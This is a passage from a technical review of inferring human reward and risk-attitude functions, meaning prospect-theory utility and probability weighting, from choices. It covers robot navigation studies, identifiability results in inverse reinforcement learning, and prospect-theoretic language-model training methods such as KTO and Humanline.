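where the researcher can measure the features f and wants to learn the weights k. Applying a curved g to this sum usually gives something that is no longer a weighted sum of the features, so only a change of scale remains possible. If the features vary enough, the researcher can learn the ratios of the weights and the shape of u.

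But assuming a linear reward can attribute curvature in the reward to u. Suppose the robot's owner cares a lot about the first 50 centimetres of clearance and little about the next 50, and is risk-neutral in the value they place on clearance. A linear reward can't express this, so the fit will make u concave and report an aversion to risk. No choice can reveal the mistake if clearance is the only feature, but riskless choices can if there is a second feature, such as delay. A linear reward implies that if 10 centimetres of clearance make up for one second of delay, they do so at every distance, and the researcher can ask whether that is true.

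A reward known from elsewhere also works, such as an amount of money, or the score in a task if the person has accepted that score as the goal. The problem then reduces to the ones in earlier sections.

The third possibility is that rewards add up over time and the person applies u to the total. An episode with outcomes a and b then has the subjective value u(r(a) + r(b)). Replacing r with g(r) changes which sums are equal unless g only rescales, so comparisons between sequences can be enough to identify r.

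### A two-stage scheme

Because rewards add, one approach is to learn the reward first, from choices without risk, and then the attitude to risk. Ranking single outcomes is not enough to learn the reward, because applying any increasing function g to the rewards leaves the ranking unchanged. But suppose the person finds one dinner exactly as good as a coffee on each of three days. Since u is increasing, the dinner and the three coffees have the same total reward, whatever the shape of u, so dinner has three times the reward of coffee.

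In the second stage, the researcher keeps these rewards fixed and asks about gambles. The three answers above gave w and a ratio of subjective values of 0.42. With a power function, this means that

$$\frac{u(1)}{u(3)} = 3^{-\alpha} = 0.42,$$

so α is about 0.79. A researcher who ignored distortion would have read the ratio as 0.5 and reported 0.63.

When answers are noisy, each stage is a maximum-likelihood fit. The first fits r to the riskless choices, and the second fits u, w and λ to the risky ones, given r. Because the second stage treats the estimated r as exact, it is better to finish by fitting both sets of answers jointly, so that uncertainty about r carries over into u.

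The scheme relies on several assumptions:

- Rewards have to add up. If the person tires of coffee and the third cup is worth only 0.4 of the first, dinner has a reward of 2.4, not 3, and the correct α is 0.99. A little boredom would pass for a strongly curved utility function.
- The person has to value outcomes the same way in both stages, from the same reference point. If giving up a usual coffee feels like a loss, loss aversion has already entered the riskless answers.
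- The "riskless" outcomes must be certain in the person's mind. Someone who suspects that the restaurant may be closed is evaluating a gamble.

Choices between sure outcomes may not be enough to estimate rewards in the first stage. Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often a person picks one outcome over another depends on the difference between the outcomes' values, but those values could be either rewards or utilities. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 4, and utility is the square root of reward. If the choice frequencies depend on differences in utility, the first stage will estimate rewards of 0, 1 and 2. In the second stage, a straight line will then fit the gambles perfectly, and the researcher will conclude that the person's utility function has no curvature.

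The stages can also run in the opposite order. The researcher first learns u and w from gambles for money, where the reward is known, and then uses them to infer the reward of other outcomes. This works only if the person has the same attitude to risk in both domains. The evidence on stability suggests this is plausible for other financial decisions but doubtful for most non-financial ones.

### A simulated robot among pedestrians

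*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests joint estimation of the reward and the CPT parameters, using linear features to distinguish the two. A robot moves among simulated pedestrians in corridors, intersections, doorways and open spaces. It can go forward, slow down, stop, turn left or right, or move diagonally forward to either side. Because the pedestrians' movements involve chance, Tung and colleagues simulated each action 50 times in each scene and used the 50 results as the action's outcome distribution.

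Five features describe each result, and the true reward is their weighted sum:

| Feature | True weight |
|---|---|
| Smallest distance to a pedestrian | 0.10 |
| How far pedestrians deviate because of the robot | −0.20 |
| Progress towards the goal | 0.30 |
| Smoothness of the path | 0.05 |
| Number of collisions | −0.25 |

Synthetic users then compared pairs of actions, with choice probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. One user ranked actions by average reward, and two others ranked them by CPT value. The milder of these two had the 1992 parameters. The other, called "Strong", had exponents of 0.80, a λ of 3 and a distortion parameter of 0.50 for both gains and losses.

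Tung and colleagues trained two learners on these comparisons. The expected-utility learner assumed that users care about average reward and estimated only the five weights. The CPT learner estimated the weights and the CPT parameters together. They scored each learner in new scenes by its action regret, which is how much worse its chosen action is than the user's own choice, measured by the user's true values.

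| Synthetic user | Expected-utility learner | CPT learner |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Lowest regret | Higher regret |
| CPT, 1992 parameters | Regret stays higher | Regret falls steadily with more comparisons |
| CPT, Strong | Regret stays higher | Regret falls steadily with more comparisons |

The CPT learner does worse with the first user because it has to estimate parameters that this user doesn't need. A rare collision illustrates why it does better with the other two. The simulation uses Prelec's formula for w, although the 1992 parameters belong to a different formula. With 0.69, the 1992 value for losses, Prelec's formula gives the worst of 50 equally likely results a weight of 0.077 instead of 0.02. With a λ of 2.25, a loss of one unit then counts nearly nine times its expected value if it happens in one run out of 50, but only about twice its expected value if it happens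 in half of the runs. The expected-utility learner can't match both because it has a single weight for collisions.

Tung and colleagues conclude that the CPT learner can separate the reward weights from sensitivity to risk. This is plausible given the linear features, but action regret doesn't test it. A learner with the wrong reward and a compensating error in u would choose the same actions and have no regret. A direct test would compare the estimated weights with the true ones, or use the learned reward in an agent with a different attitude to risk.

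The comparison also doesn't show which part of CPT matters, because the expected-utility learner lacks curvature, loss aversion and distortion. A third learner with a flexible u but no distortion would have helped separate the effect of distortion from that of the other two.

The largest limitations come from using simulated users, and Tung and colleagues leave validation with people to future work. The CPT learner was given the right family of formulas, so it only had to find the parameters, and the true reward was linear in features it could observe. A real person might not fit any of these assumptions, and would not know the distribution of 50 simulated results for each action. Fifty results are also few for rare accidents, since a collision with a 1% chance will be missing from all of them about 60% of the time.

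### When the decision rule is unknown too

Tung and colleagues built into their learner the assumption that users choose by CPT value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what can be inferred without knowing how a person chooses. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R).

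Every reward function is then compatible with every policy, because for any reward R and policy π we can choose a planner that outputs π no matter what the reward is. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because π can already include what the person would do in every situation. An agent that optimises a reward inferred this way could do at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

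Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that the usual response to such results, preferring simple explanations, fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Any explanation of the behaviour contains enough information to produce π, so it can't be much simpler than π. But a few absurd explanations are hardly more complicated than π. In one, the planner ignores the reward, and in another, the person is rewarded for doing whatever they do. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person wants the exact opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it.

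Their proofs about the absurd explanations assume a programming language in which a few basic operations are short to write. They argue only informally that the sensible explanation is more complicated, on the grounds that human judgements about bias involve many details that behaviour alone doesn't settle. The weaker conclusion, that simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its negative, doesn't depend on this informal argument.

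CPT is a planner with most of its structure fixed in advance, which excludes some of these explanations:

| Explanation of the behaviour | Does CPT exclude it? | Reason, or what would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| The person ignores the reward | Yes | Choices have to follow CPT values |
| The person wants the opposite and picks the worst option | Yes | u is increasing, and better options are more likely choices |
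| The reward is 1 for each action the person takes and 0 for any other | No | A reward that depends only on outcomes or known features |
| The reward is g(r), with u adjusted to match | No | A known, linear or additive reward |

CPT does not rule out the third explanation, because a person with this reward can guarantee the highest possible return by acting as they do. A person with any increasing u and any w will prefer a guaranteed maximum. Assumptions specific to prospect theory, such as the shape of w, therefore cannot exclude this explanation, but a restriction on the reward does.

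The second exclusion depends on knowing the person's beliefs. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and expect to win because few hands beat hers. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and expect to lose because he has been betting confidently. Calling is sensible in both cases, although her reward in one is the negative of her reward in the other. The drivers at the roundabout posed the same problem, since nobody knew what they believed about the other car.

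Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions that rule out absurd explanations "normative", because they define what counts as a preference or a mistake and can't be established by observation alone. CPT's separation of reward from attitude to risk is one such assumption, since choosing whether to put someone's horror of collisions in r or in λ partly means deciding what to call a preference.

### Learning the bias with a neural network

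Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to get around the impossibility result with assumptions much weaker than CPT. They represented the planner with a neural network and assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This assumption alone doesn't rule out the mirror-image explanation, so each of the two versions of their method adds another. One version assumes that the reward is known in some tasks, learns the planner from those, and then infers the reward in other tasks. The other assumes that the person is close to optimal and starts from a network trained to imitate an optimal planner.

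They tested both versions on simulated people moving around a 14-by-14 grid with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some were optimal, some short-sighted or prone to temptation, and some overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a noisy counterpart. The score is the reward an agent obtains by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

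| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67% |
| Assume the person is noisily optimal | 80% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting close to optimal | 86% |
| Learn the planner, with neither assumption | 3% |

Learning the planner therefore beat assuming the wrong one on average. The advantage was less clear for the overconfident people, whose errors about probabilities are the closest to probability distortion. With some rewards known, the learned planner scored 82% for the overconfident person without noise, compared with 87.5% for assuming optimality. For the overconfident person with noise, it scored 79%, compared with 84% for assuming noisy optimality.

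Using a network also lowered performance. For an optimal person, an exact planning model scored 98%, while the learned planner with some known rewards scored 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that, at least for the foreseeable future, agents need something between fully learned planners and fixed assumptions about bias. CPT with fitted parameters would be one such compromise, though none of their simulated people had CPT preferences.

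The last row of the table demonstrates the impossibility argument in practice. Without either assumption, the method inferred a nearly worthless reward, yet it predicted the optimal person's actions on new grids with 72% accuracy, compared with 64% for the version that started close to optimal. Good predictions of choices are therefore poor evidence that the reward is right, which is one more reason to be careful with Tung and colleagues' regret scores.

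Irrationality can also make the reward easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a hole near two rewards. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, but an optimist heads for the larger reward and so reveals which one it is. Someone who overweights small probabilities might similarly reveal preferences between prizes that a risk-neutral person wouldn't bother to pursue.

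### Almost the right model

Nobody will estimate u and w exactly, so the effect of small errors matters. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a learner with the wrong model of behaviour still infers a good enough reward from unlimited data. The common model they examine extends the logistic choice rule to sequential tasks, so that the agent is more likely to take actions with a higher expected return.

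If the learner only has to find the best policy, this model works even when the person follows a different rule, as long as that rule takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the learner has to rank all policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about the level of noise. If the learner instead assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, that assumption must be exactly right.

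People with CPT preferences fail even the lenient condition. Someone who usually turns down $9 for a 5% chance of $100 is usually choosing the action with the lower expected return. A learner that assumes noisy maximisation of expected return is therefore not guaranteed to find this person's reward, however many choices it observes.

In their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure error as a distance between reward functions instead of classing a reward function as right or wrong. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that for a very wide class of models, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed probabilities of the environment removes any guarantee that the distance is below 0.5. An equally small error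 in the discount rate, which sets how much less later rewards count, has the same effect.

Such a small error can matter. Suppose we add 1,000 to the reward whenever a coin lands heads and subtract 1,000 whenever it lands tails. If the coin is fair, this changes no policy's expected return, so a learner that believes the coin is fair can't rule out the extra reward. But if the probability of heads is 51%, the extra reward adds an average of 20 per toss, which may outweigh everything the person cares about. The theorem applies directly when a person's beliefs about probabilities differ from the researcher's. It doesn't directly cover CPT, where weights depend on ranks, but a learner with a slightly wrong w also combines outcomes with slightly wrong weights.

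These are worst cases, and they depend on allowing almost any reward. A reward built from five known features probably could not include a hidden bonus of 1,000 on heads. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the reward could remove the counterexamples, provided that the true reward meets the restriction. The linear assumption may therefore rule out these cases as well as separate r from u, but it does more damage if it is false. Experiments offer some hope to a researcher who adds CPT to a learner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Chan and others, who found that wrong models of behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve.

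A learner that assumes people compare average returns can't learn more about random rewards than their averages. As *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out, these comparisons stay the same under any change to the rewards that preserves their means. The missing information doesn't matter for an agent that maximises average return, but an agent with CPT preferences also needs to know how the rewards vary.

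### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

Choices that look like an attitude to risk may have another explanation. In many methods, a person compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the learner assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge how good the decisions in each clip were. They measure this with regret, which here means the expected return that the agent gave up:

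$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[\,V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\,\big].$$

V* is the best expected return available in situation sₜ, and Q* is the expected return after taking action aₜ and acting optimally afterwards. The probability of preferring a clip is a logistic function of the difference in regret.

The two models rank clips differently when a clip ends before the consequences of the behaviour occur. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, a car speeds towards a wall but the clip stops before the crash, while in another clip a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, although the driving is better in the second. The models also differ when the outcome depends on luck, as with a winning lottery ticket, which brings a high return even though buying it was a bad decision.

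When outcomes depend on luck, this model and CPT can explain the same answers. Suppose a robot can wait, for a return of 0, or hurry past a pedestrian, for a return of 1 if it passes safely and −39 if it collides. The chance of a collision is 5%. A person watches the robot hurry past safely and says that it should have waited. A learner that adds up the rewards in the clips would have given the opposite answer a probability of 73%. Fear of rare accidents could explain the person's answer, and CPT with the 1992 parameters predicts it. But a risk-neutral person who judges decisions rather than outcomes would also prefer waiting, because hurrying loses 1 on average.

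To distinguish the explanations, the researcher needs cases where the risky action is better on average. If the chance of a collision falls to 2%, hurrying gains 0.2 on average, and the regret model predicts that the person will choose it 55% of the time. With the 1992 parameters, hurrying has a CPT value of about −2.7, so a person who judges actions by CPT value will still choose waiting 93% of the time.

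Knox and colleagues proved that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret determine a reward function with the right optimal policies. Preferences based on summed rewards sometimes fail to, for example when they contain no noise or when each clip shows only one step. In a grid-world task with human judges, the regret model also predicted preferences better and led to better policies. That task involved no chance, so the result can't show how people judge risky decisions. The regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions, which is harder in unfamiliar tasks.

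Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the interface presents the question. Researchers fitting u and w should therefore ask people to compare actions whose possible results they can see, as Tung and colleagues' synthetic users did, rather than clips of single results.

People may also distort probabilities while judging decisions. A model of this would measure regret in CPT value instead of expected return. But V* and Q* normally come from dynamic programming, which can miss the best plan under CPT. So the researcher would first have to decide whether the person judges each decision by the original plan or by reevaluating the options when the decision is made.

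## What preference training of language models can and cannot reveal

The preference data that developers use to train language models is plentiful, but it contains no information about w, because people compare finished texts without being told the probability of any outcome. Methods that bring prospect theory into language-model training take its functions from other sources.

### Comparing two finished texts

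In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual two steps. Developers first fit a reward model to these choices, using the Bradley-Terry model. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to a reference model, often its own version from before this training.

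A person who has read both answers is choosing between two certain outcomes. If a text y has reward r(y), its CPT value is w(1)u(r(y)), and every distortion function has w(1) = 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing y₁ over y₂ therefore depends only on u(r(y₁)) − u(r(y₂)) and the amount of noise. The likelihood of the whole record is then the same for every w, no matter how many pairs it contains. The same is true under any other choice rule based on CPT values. The comparisons provide information only about u(r(y)), which can be treated as a single reward function with no separate u.

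The missing function matters because a language model picks its answers partly at random, so relying on one is a gamble. Suppose one assistant always gives answers with a subjective value of 1, while another gives answers worth 1.2 in 99% of cases and a harmful answer worth −10 in the other 1%. The second has the higher average, 1.09, so training that maximises the average score would favour it. Its CPT value under the 1992 distortion functions is only 0.70, so a person with those functions would prefer the first. This person would still compare individual texts exactly as someone who doesn't distort probabilities would.

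### When a text is itself a gamble

One objection is that readers often don't know what a text will lead to. For example, someone choosing between two computer scripts may worry that the faster one will delete a file. They are then choosing between prospects over consequences, so the probability-distortion function w affects their choice.

But the record contains only the texts and the choice. One reader may pick the slower script because they believe the risk of deletion is 1% and give it a weight of 4%, as the 1992 function for losses does. Another may believe the risk is 4% and not distort it. A third may believe the risk is 1% and not distort it, but mind losing the file four times as much as the others do. A reward model can fit all three readers by giving the faster script a low score.

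To use this uncertainty, a researcher would have to record the possible consequences of each text and the probability the reader assigned to each. The same consequences would also have to appear at several probabilities, so the researcher could work out w as in the example of dinner and coffee.

The researcher could instead tell people how often each assistant gives each kind of answer, then ask them to choose between the assistants. Each assistant would then be a gamble with known probabilities, and its texts would be the outcomes. This takes more of people's time than comparing two texts, but their choices would depend on w.

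### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, adapted prospect theory to language models without collecting such data. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. It first measures how much more likely the model in training, π_θ, is to give answer y to prompt x than the reference model, π_ref:

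$$r_\theta(x,y) = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This log ratio takes the place of money in prospect theory. KTO then subtracts a reference point z₀ and applies the logistic function σ:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable,}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

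This β is not the exponent for losses in the 1992 formula. The loss is the average of λ_D − v over desirable answers and λ_U − v over undesirable ones. Suppose training has made an answer 20 times as likely, so r_θ is 3.0, while z₀ is 1, β is 0.1 and both weights are 1. The loss for that answer is 0.45 if it is desirable and 0.55 if it is undesirable. The loss falls as desirable answers become more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

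The reference point, z₀, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model in training and the reference model, which is the average of r_θ over answers that the model in training would give. If the model gains on a desirable answer only by drifting away from the reference model in general, z₀ rises too and cancels the gain. Sampling new answers to calculate z₀ would be slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a batch with the answer to another prompt, averages the log ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased. They describe the reference point as the reward a person expects, but they calculate it from the two models and don't measure anyone's expectations. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu found little evidence that people compare outcomes with their expectations, even when the outcomes are sums of money.

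KTO uses the logistic function in place of the 1992 power function, which made training numerically unstable. Like the power function, the logistic function is concave for gains and convex for losses, but it levels off, so extreme cases have little effect on training. When β(r_θ − z₀) reaches 5, the slope is less than 3% of its maximum. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this can protect the model from mislabelled examples but can also prevent it from learning from difficult examples that it needs.

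The weights λ_D and λ_U replace λ, but they depend on whether an answer is labelled desirable or undesirable, whereas λ depends on whether the outcome is a gain or a loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues set both weights to 1 by default. When the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, n_D and n_U, differ, they recommend keeping λ_D n_D/(λ_U n_U) between 1 and 1.5, a range they found by experiment. With ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, this makes λ_D 10 to 15 times λ_U. Desirable examples then have at least as much total weight as undesirable ones, the opposite of loss aversion. They also say that giving undesirable answers more weight may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

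They leave out w because people don't see the full probability distribution of a language model's answers. That is true of someone rating one answer, and it is why such ratings can't identify w. It is less convincing for someone who uses the model every day and has an impression of how often it fails.

### What the benchmark scores say about people

KTO performed well. It matched or exceeded Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), an earlier method that trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model, for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Ethayarajh and colleagues also changed parts of the loss and measured the effect on two sets of reasoning problems:

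| Version of the loss | GSM8K (mathematics) | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| No reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| Value function concave everywhere | 42.5% | 43.2% |
| Value function a straight line | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| Undesirable answers count twice as much | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| Desirable answers count twice as much | 43.0% | 45.3% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |

The benchmarks in the table measure how many problems a model solves. That depends on how the loss function affects training as well as on any resemblance to people, so the table should not be read as evidence about human utility. The S-shaped curve did better than the alternatives, as a supporter of prospect theory might hope, but counting undesirable answers twice, the setting closest to the 1992 estimate of loss aversion, lowered both scores.

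The recommended values of β also vary in a way that measurements of people's risk aversion would not. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that β controls risk aversion, but they recommend values from 0.05 to 0.50 for the same dataset, depending on the model and its earlier training. A person's attitude to risk can't depend on which language model a developer later trains on that person's answers.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" proves that pairwise comparisons don't determine the values in KTO. Suppose two answers to a prompt have rewards of 3 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person prefers the first answer with a probability of 88%. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes neither this probability nor the best policy. But if the reference point stays at 0 and β is 1, the logistic values change from 0.95 and 0.73 to 0.50 and 0.12. Comparisons therefore can't show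 whether the person saw the answers as gains or losses.

Labels on single answers could help here, because a person who calls an answer undesirable has placed it below some threshold. But in most of their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues created these labels from pairs, assuming that the preferred answer was desirable and the other undesirable. If both answers are bad, the less bad one is still labelled desirable. They call the assumption naive and leave a better conversion to future work.

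### Humanline and the perceived distribution

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) added a form of probability distortion to explain why language models usually learn better from their own fresh answers (online training) than from a fixed collection of other models' answers (offline training). It argues that training should use answers in proportion to how likely people perceive them to be, and that a model's own answers come closer to this perceived distribution.

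Nobody has measured that distribution, and Liu and colleagues consider it intractable to infer for so many possible outputs. They assume that people distort the probabilities of texts the way they distort those of money prizes, and use the 1992 formula. They also assume that texts more extreme than the one in question have negligible total probability, so a text with probability p gets the weight w(p). For very small p, this is close to p^γ, which they can split into one factor per token (a word or part of a word). The resulting rule keeps or rejects each token at random, with a chance that depends on the ratio of its probabilities under the model in training and the reference model.

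The second assumption can't be true of most texts. If a text ranks in the middle of the good texts, the better ones have substantial total probability, so the cumulative rule gives it a weight nearly proportional to its probability p. Doubling p then roughly doubles the weight but raises p^0.61 by only 53%. Liu and colleagues argue that the assumption holds for the few texts good or bad enough to be worth training on.

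The rule also distorts probabilities less than intended. It keeps each token with a chance proportional to the ratio of the token's probabilities under the two models, raised to the power γ. If the two models are identical, every ratio is 1 and every token is equally likely to be kept. The surviving tokens then follow the model's true probabilities, which a person with γ = 0.61 would distort.

In practice, Liu and colleagues mostly use a simpler procedure that combines clipping and syncing. Clipping limits each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48. They prove that a more general version of their random rule turns into clipping in the limit, and that a similar step in the widely used training methods PPO and GRPO is a special case. But the parameters derived from γ go to infinity in this limit, so no part of the clipping range corresponds to a person's γ. Syncing regularly updates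 the reference model to the previous version of the model in training, because people's standard for judging the model should change as it improves.

They tested the procedure by training Llama3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions. The table shows how often GPT-4.1, acting as judge, preferred its answers to those of a stronger model, after adjusting for length:

| Training method | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online | Online with Humanline |
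|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| DPO | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% | 26.8% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% | 26.1% |

Humanline closed the gap between offline and online training, and with GRPO it took less than a sixth as long as online training. Its results still depended on the quality of the data. For a larger model, Gemma2-27B-Instruct, DPO with Humanline reached 67.5% when trained on one set of offline answers and 56.3% when trained on another, compared with 66.5% for online training.

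These results are useful for engineering but are weak evidence that the method mimics human perception. Most of the improvement came from syncing, which doesn't distort probabilities, although clipping was necessary to close the gap fully. Five clipping ranges gave win rates between 22.6% and 24.8%, with standard errors of about 1.3 points, so we couldn't infer a distortion function from performance even if each range corresponded to one.

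In a second test, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to solve mathematics problems, with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. With Humanline, it reached the same 59.3% accuracy as with online training while generating new training answers 64 times less often. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may matter even here, because the model reasons in language. A simpler explanation is that clipping and syncing make it easier to learn from old answers. To test their theory, researchers could measure how people perceive a model's output distribution, then check whether a procedure fitted to those measurements works better than one fitted to measurements of other people.

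| Component | KTO | Humanline |
|---|---|---|
| Utility shape | Logistic, chosen for numerical stability | Taken from the method it modifies |
| Reference point | Divergence between two models | Reference model updated at a tuned interval |
| Loss aversion | Weights tuned on benchmarks | Taken from the method it modifies |
| Distortion function | None | 1992 formula in the theory, tuned clipping range in practice |
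| Estimated from people's choices under risk | Nothing | Nothing |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that prospect theory may not carry over from money to generated text, and they ask whether γ should be personalised.

### Learning the shape of a loss

A developer could learn the shape of the loss from data instead of choosing it in advance. One way is to try many shapes and keep the one that produces the best language model. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this on a small scale when they tuned β and the two weights.

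More recent methods also choose shapes for performance. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, penalise the model if tokens in a rejected answer become too improbable. They set the exponent that controls this penalty to 2.5, but treat it as adjustable and compare models trained with other values. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, adapt the KTO loss for control tasks, such as those in robotics, using clips of behaviour labelled safe or unsafe. They keep the logistic shape and set the weights for safe and unsafe clips from the number of each and an adjustable constant. With 900 safe clips, 100 unsafe ones and a constant of 1, each unsafe clip counts nine times as much as a safe one. They connect these weights with loss aversion, but the factor of nine comes from the ratio of safe to unsafe clips in the dataset.

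Estimating a u and w that describe people would require a different objective. The researcher would fit both functions to people's choices between uncertain outputs, then test them on new choices by the same people. These estimates should change when the people change, but not when a developer switches to another language model or optimiser. The functions that work best for training may instead change with the model or optimiser and stay the same when the people change.

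### Comparing CPT agents with RLHF

Lepel and Barakat compare their CPT agents with RLHF as two ways of using human preferences. They consider CPT better when risk is critical and can be modelled explicitly, and RLHF better for complex preferences that nobody can write down. They note that RLHF depends heavily on the quality of its feedback and can amplify people's biases.

Their claim that CPT is easier to explain is true of its attitude to risk, which can be described with a few numbers. But the reward model in RLHF has to learn why one paragraph is better than another, and these numbers don't describe that. A CPT agent that writes text would need an equally complicated reward model. Even the numbers for risk can be misleading when read separately, since errors in u and w can offset each other.

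RLHF also relies on a predefined model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two of its assumptions, that preferences depend only on differences in reward and that they are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. According to the paper, both assumptions fail in practice. Choosing between RLHF and a prospect-theoretic method therefore means choosing between different assumptions about people, and RLHF's are less visible because it doesn't require setting an explicit behavioral parameter such as the loss-aversion coefficient λ.

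CPT reduces the cost of data only if the reward is already known. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) notes that collecting paired comparisons at scale can be expensive and slow, and Liu and colleagues used about 10,000 pairs for offline DPO. Measuring one person's u and w takes perhaps a few hundred choices, and copying the 1992 parameters takes none. This could be a large saving for a portfolio, where the reward is money. For a language model, the choices about risk would add to the data needed, because someone would still have to compare texts to teach the model what a good answer is.

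Lepel and Barakat concede that RLHF can adapt to changing preferences through new feedback, whereas CPT's utility function u and probability-distortion function w are fixed. But RLHF adapts only if developers collect new feedback and train again. Developers can also re-estimate u and w, and may need fewer answers to do so than to update a reward model. New comparisons of texts will show a change in a person's tastes, but they will stay the same if only the person's distortion function changes.

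That also limits Lepel and Barakat's suggestion to design an initial reward with CPT and refine it with RLHF. Comparisons of finished texts could correct the subjective value of each answer, but not the designer's choice of w.

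## Training an agent on learned functions, and whether it should copy human distortions

Once a researcher has estimated someone's u and w, an agent can look for the policy whose return has the highest CPT value under those estimates. Dynamic programming can miss the best policy when w distorts probabilities, so researchers instead start with an arbitrary policy and improve it in small steps. Errors in the estimates affect the resulting policy, sometimes disproportionately. People also disagree about whether an agent should act on someone's distortion function, even a perfectly estimated one, or treat it as a mistake.

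### The CPT policy gradient

Let J be the CPT value of a policy, and let ω be the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The method of Prashanth and colleagues gets only one comparison of CPT values from each random perturbation of ω, which provides little information for adjusting thousands of weights. Lepel and Barakat instead derived a formula for the gradient of J with respect to ω that uses the actions taken in every simulated run.

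For gains, J is the integral over z of w⁺(P), where P is the probability that the utility of the return exceeds z.

1. A small change in ω changes P. By the chain rule, this changes w⁺(P) by the slope of w⁺ at P times the change in P.
2. P is the total probability of all runs with a utility above z. The gradient of a run's probability is that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Only the policy's own action probabilities depend on ω, so the agent needs no model of the environment.
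3. A run counts towards P at every z below its own utility, so its contributions add up to an integral from 0 to that utility.

Losses work the same way, and the result is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\varphi(R)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\Big],$$

$$\varphi(R) = \int_0^{u^+(R)} (w^+)'\big(P(u^+ > z)\big)\,dz \;-\; \int_0^{u^-(R)} (w^-)'\big(P(u^- > z)\big)\,dz.$$

Here R is the return of a run, aₜ is the action at step t, and hₜ is everything that happened before it. The run's actions receive credit φ(R), which depends on the values of u but only on the slope of w. If w leaves probabilities unchanged, φ(R) is u(R), and if u also leaves returns unchanged, the formula is the ordinary policy gradient.

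Suppose a policy returns nothing in 50% of runs, $50 in 49% and $100 in 1%. With the 1992 functions, a $50 run gets a credit of 16, which is the slope of w at 50% (0.51) times the utility of $50 (31.3). A $100 run gets the same 16 plus the slope of w at 1% (3.1) times the extra utility of $100 over $50 (26.3), for a total of 98. Training therefore reinforces the actions in a $100 run six times as strongly as those in a $50 run. Without probability distortion, the ratio would be 1.8.

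The agent doesn't know P, so it simulates a batch of runs, sorts the returns, and estimates it as the share of runs that did better. The algorithm as printed then averages the gradients of the log probabilities over the batch and multiplies this average by φ, but the formula multiplies each run's gradient by that run's own φ before averaging. The order matters because the gradients average to zero. Suppose two actions are equally likely, with φ values of 2 and 1 and gradients of 0.5 and −0.5. The formula gives 0.25, while the printed step gives 0 however large the batch is.

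This doesn't affect the theorem, and the code probably multiplies run by run, since the simulated agents did learn. But Lepel and Barakat prove their convergence and sample-size guarantees for the printed version, so those guarantees need a new proof.

### Tests against older methods

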